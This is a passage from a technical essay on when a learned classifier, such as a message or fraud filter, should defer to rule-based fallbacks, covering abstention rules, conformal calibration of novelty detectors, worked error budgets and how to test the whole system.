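The streaming experiment comes closest to the right evidence. Rotman and colleagues plot ten of their mismatched pairs of networks in detail, and Buffer-Based beat Pensieve in nine of them. But these results are averages over whole sessions, so the detector might still have switched to Buffer-Based at moments when Pensieve was doing well.

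### When deferring costs less

The oldest rule for abstaining is Chow's rule, from 1970. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c, a classifier should decide only when it is at least 1 − c confident. For example, if human review is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier needs to be at least 90% confident.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the fixed cost with the losses of whoever decides instead. The system should defer on x if

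model's expected loss on x > fallback's expected loss on x + cost of deferring

If all errors are equally bad, this is the comparison of probabilities that Jitkrittum and colleagues used. The general form also covers errors with unequal losses. Suppose that missing a fraud has a loss of 10, blocking a legitimate message has a loss of 1, and deferring adds no loss of its own. The classifier would allow a message that has a 5% chance of being fraud, while the rules would block it by default. Allowing it has an expected loss of 0.5 and blocking it 0.95, so the classifier should decide. If the chance of fraud were 15%, the expected losses would be 1.5 and 0.85, and the system should defer. The two losses are equal when the chance of fraud is about 9%.

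The same calculation shows that a classifier with accurate probabilities would not need the rules, because it could block the message whenever blocking had the lower expected loss. Mozannar and Sontag were mainly interested in human experts, who may have information the model lacks. A blocklist works from the same message as the classifier and can only choose between the same two actions, so deferring to it can reduce the expected loss only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong. A designer can use labels to check and correct those probabilities on familiar messages, but few or no labels exist for unfamiliar ones, so the system needs a separate measure of familiarity.

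Mozannar and Sontag also train the classifier and the deferral decision together, by giving the network one extra output that means "defer". Training requires examples of the fallback's decisions. These are expensive to collect from people, but if the fallback is a set of written rules, a program can produce them by running the rules over an entire archive. Joint training lets the classifier specialise. In one of their illustrations, an expert is always right about the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only separate the labels with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, it compromises between the groups and will probably do badly on both. Joint training lets it concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A spam classifier could similarly leave banned phrases to the blocklist. But the network learns the "defer" output from the same training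 data as its other outputs, so it may be just as unreliable on a new kind of message.

### Combining the chance of error with novelty

A system may have good reason to reject both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best possible rule for a mixture of the two. It rejects x if

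(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − P) + c_out × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

P is the probability of the most likely label, so 1 − P is the chance that the classifier is wrong if x is familiar. The densities p_in(x) and p_out(x) describe how common inputs like x are among familiar and unfamiliar data. c_in is the penalty for rejecting a familiar input, and c_out is the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one. If p_in(x) is zero, the system always rejects x.

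With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, four messages might come out like this:

| Message | Chance of error (1 − P) | Density ratio | Left side of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.013 | Accept |
| Newsletter with mixed labels | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.228 | Reject |
| Polite note of a new kind | 0.02 | 1 | 0.310 | Reject |
| Slightly odd offer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.210 | Reject |

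Neither term alone is enough to reject the slightly odd offer, but their sum is. Setting c_out to zero removes the novelty term and leaves Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the rule depends only on the density ratio and not on the chance of error.

Designers rarely know c_in and c_out directly. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest choosing instead how serious it is to accept an unfamiliar input and what share of inputs the system may reject. The designer then adjusts the one remaining number until the system stays within that share. For a message filter, the limit might depend on how many messages reviewers can read in a day.

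The density of unfamiliar inputs is harder to obtain. The designer can use a novelty score in place of the density ratio, or estimate the ratio from unlabelled traffic that contains some unfamiliar inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues tried both on photographs, using test sets that were half familiar and half unfamiliar. They averaged the weighted error over all rejection rates, so lower scores are better. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, a version trained with random images as unfamiliar examples scored 0.289, while one trained only on familiar images scored 0.205. When they were resized photographs of scenes, the version trained with random images did better, scoring 0.187 against 0.321. Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs is therefore risky when the designer doesn't know what kind will arrive.

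Their rule counts every accepted unfamiliar input as a mistake. This makes sense for an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, because no available label is right. But a message in Icelandic has a right label, which the classifier and the fallback each may or may not choose. To use the rule for deferral, a designer would have to replace its fixed penalties with the losses of the classifier and the fallback on unfamiliar messages.

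### Calibration on familiar data

A simpler approach sets the threshold from familiar data alone. In conformal calibration, the designer sets aside n familiar inputs that the detector did not train on and computes their novelty scores. A new input with score s then gets the value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

and the system defers if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the designer will tolerate. In this method, a false alarm means any familiar input that the detector flags, whether or not the classifier would have been right about it.

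Suppose four of 999 calibration messages score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a system with α at 1% defers. An equivalent method is to sort the calibration scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here the threshold is the 990th score, and the system defers on any message that scores above it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this method for a learned safety filter.

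Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) explain in *Beyond Validity* that a familiar input then triggers deferral with probability at most α. If the new message comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. This holds for any novelty score, however poor, but the system needs enough calibration data to be able to defer at all. With 50 calibration messages, the lowest possible p is 1/51, or about 2%, so a system with α at 1% would never defer, and it needs at least 99 messages to do so.

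The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, while a company normally has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an unlucky set can make the false-alarm rate too high. With 999 calibration messages and α at 1%, the actual rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. A designer who wants more certainty can use a stricter cut-off. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a search procedure for finding one that keeps the rate below a target with a chosen probability. In this example, deferring only when p is at most 0.6% makes it at least 90% certain that the rate stays below 1%, but the system will then catch fewer unfamiliar messages.

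Mail changes over time, which breaks the assumption that new messages come from the same source as the calibration set. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) describes an adaptive prediction method that keeps re-estimating its significance level from recent observations and achieves the intended coverage over long periods. Using the same idea in a message filter could be dangerous, because a filter that adjusted its threshold to keep deferral at 1% during a wave of new fraud would pass most of the fraud to the classifier. Visit counts updated during live use have the same weakness.

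Calibrating a detector on familiar data does not ensure that it will detect unfamiliar data. A detector that scored messages at random would still satisfy the guarantee, deferring on 1% of familiar messages and 1% of new frauds. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies harmful shifts in the inputs of models for tabular data, makes the same distinction about its own method. Its calibration result controls only false alarms. Detection depends on a separate condition about how far apart the familiar and shifted data are in the model's features. For small shifts, the theory may provide no detection guarantee, even if the detector works in practice.

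### Errors in 100,000 inputs

Whether a given false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on the error rates of the classifier and the rules. Suppose a filter receives 100,000 inputs, of which 2,000 are unfamiliar. The classifier is wrong on 1% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones. The rules are wrong on 10% of both kinds. The detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and sends those 1,800 to the rules.

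| | Classifier's errors, familiar | Classifier's errors, unfamiliar | Rules' errors, familiar | Rules' errors, unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 980 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 1,380 |
| Deferral, 5% false alarms | 931 | 40 | 490 | 180 | 1,641 |
| Deferral, 1% false alarms | 970 | 40 | 98 | 180 | 1,288 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, deferral makes the filter worse, even though the detector is good and the rules make half as many errors as the classifier on unfamiliar inputs. The rules make 180 fewer errors than the classifier would on the 1,800 unfamiliar inputs they receive. But the detector also sends them 4,900 familiar inputs, on which they make 490 errors and the classifier would have made 49.

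Each false alarm adds 0.09 errors on average, so 2,000 of them cancel the 180 saved. That is about 2% of the familiar inputs. Put another way, the detector has to flag unfamiliar inputs at least 44 times as often as familiar ones:

(98,000 × 0.09) / (2,000 × 0.10) = 44.1

With 90% detection, the ratio is 90 at a 1% false alarm rate and 18 at a 5% rate. Image researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, as Choi and Chung did. The false alarm rate is then 5% and the ratio cannot exceed 20, so in this example the filter would do worse even if it detected every unfamiliar input.

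The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If only 500 of the 100,000 inputs were unfamiliar, it would fall to about 0.5%. If the rules were wrong on 15% of unfamiliar inputs instead of 10%, it would be about 1%, and if they were wrong on 20%, deferral could not help at any setting. The break-even point could also be higher, because familiar inputs that look novel may be harder than average. If the classifier were wrong on 5% of the familiar inputs that the detector flagged, it would rise to about 3.7%.

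Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would leave 1,180 errors, only 15% fewer than the classifier makes alone. Most of the remaining errors are on familiar inputs, where a better classifier would help more than deferral.

### Good detection scores and worse systems

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all familiar inputs, but a filter can only use thresholds that produce very few false alarms.

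Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two detectors that both had an AUROC of 0.9. In batches of 1,000 inputs with 50 anomalies, they flagged inputs while keeping the expected share of familiar ones among those flagged at 10% or less. One detector found 0.02% of the anomalies. It gave most anomalies fairly high scores, but some familiar inputs scored as high. The other detector found 49.5%. It gave many anomalies extremely high scores and missed others almost completely.

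The score distributions in their simulation imply that, at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, the weaker detector would catch about 9% of unfamiliar inputs and the stronger one about 60%. In the example with 100,000 inputs, deferral would result in 1,451 errors with the weaker detector and 1,348 with the stronger one, compared with 1,380 without deferral. No other threshold would bring the weaker detector's total below 1,380, because it never flags unfamiliar inputs more than nine times as often as familiar ones. The stronger detector does best at a false-alarm rate of about 0.12%, where it catches 47% of unfamiliar inputs and the total falls to 1,296. A designer would need more than 800 calibration messages to set a threshold that strict.

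Changing the classifier can also improve detection of unfamiliar inputs while making the system less reliable. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares an image classifier trained in the ordinary way with one trained using CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other. The CutMix classifier was slightly more accurate and had a better AUROC for detecting handwritten digits, which were absent from its training. But its confidence was less useful for identifying its mistakes on familiar images. When the researchers counted both kinds of failure together, the ordinary classifier was more reliable.

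Their measure applies one threshold to novelty and another to confidence, and the system accepts an input only if it passes both. They then calculate an F1 score from the share of accepted inputs that are classified correctly and the share of all familiar inputs that are both accepted and classified correctly. This score suits a filter better than AUROC does, but it ignores how well the fallback would handle rejected inputs. It therefore would not show the loss in the example with 5% false alarms, or the one that *Centaur*'s cautious fallback caused.

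### A test of the whole system

A sound test compares deferral with the learned model alone, with the rules alone, and with a system that defers on the same number of inputs at random. In the example, the results would be:

| Who decides | Errors at 1% false alarms | Errors at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,380 | 1,380 |
| Rules alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Random deferral at the same rate | 1,620 | 1,958 |
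| Deferral by novelty | 1,288 | 1,641 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, deferral by novelty makes 317 fewer errors than random deferral, which shows that the detector selects inputs where the rules do relatively well. But it still makes 261 more errors than the classifier alone, so the filter would work better without deferral. If the rules alone had made the fewest errors, the service would not need the classifier.

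The test results should also include coverage and the errors of both systems on the deferred inputs. At 1% false alarms, coverage is 97.2%. The classifier would have made about 370 errors on the 2,780 deferred inputs, and the rules make 278. Deferral's entire benefit is these roughly 92 fewer errors, because the filter matches the classifier on all other inputs.

To compare deferral with the classifier alone, reviewers only need to label the deferred messages on which the classifier and the rules disagree. In the example of 100,000 inputs, there are about 570 such messages if the two make their mistakes independently, and labeling them at two minutes each would take 19 hours. The expected benefit is 92 fewer errors, with a margin of error of about 47, which is small enough for the test to detect a real improvement. With 10,000 inputs, the expected benefit would be 9 fewer errors with a margin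 of 15, so the test could easily miss it or wrongly suggest that deferral does harm.

Systems that act over time need a different method, because each action changes the later inputs. In a driving simulator, researchers could save the scene at each handover and replay it twice, once with the learned policy and once with the rule-based planner. Comparing the success rates would show directly whether the fallback was the better choice. Zhou and colleagues compared one recorded turn in roughly this way, and repeating the comparison over thousands of handovers would fill the gap in their evidence.

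A designer needs to count false alarms separately for each group of users, because the conformal guarantee limits only the overall rate. The threshold can be calibrated separately for each language, but keeping the false-alarm rate to 1% in each takes at least 99 familiar calibration messages per language.

The final test should use kinds of unfamiliar input that played no part in choosing the features or the threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues set their two thresholds using one collection of unfamiliar photographs and then tested the system on handwritten digits, where it scored 26.0 out of 100. With thresholds chosen on the digits, it scored 31.9. The best confidence threshold was 0.927 for the photographs and 0.371 for the digits. A deployed system is therefore unlikely to match a benchmark that reports the best score over all thresholds on the test data.

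The same problem affects the choice of features. Li, Lu and colleagues, who criticised detection methods for measuring the wrong thing, kept only the feature directions that best separated the training images from one unfamiliar dataset. When the directions were chosen for each dataset in this way, a standard distance measure improved by more than 10 percentage points of AUROC on average. But in a test on one network, the directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on two others.

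For a message filter, the designer could remove several kinds of fraud and several languages from the archive before training, then use some of them to set the threshold and hold back the rest for the final test. These should include frauds that closely imitate ordinary mail. In image tests by Li, Sha and colleagues, adding the best novelty score to confidence reduced average error among accepted inputs by about 15% when the foreign images were very different from the training images, but by only about 3% when they were similar.
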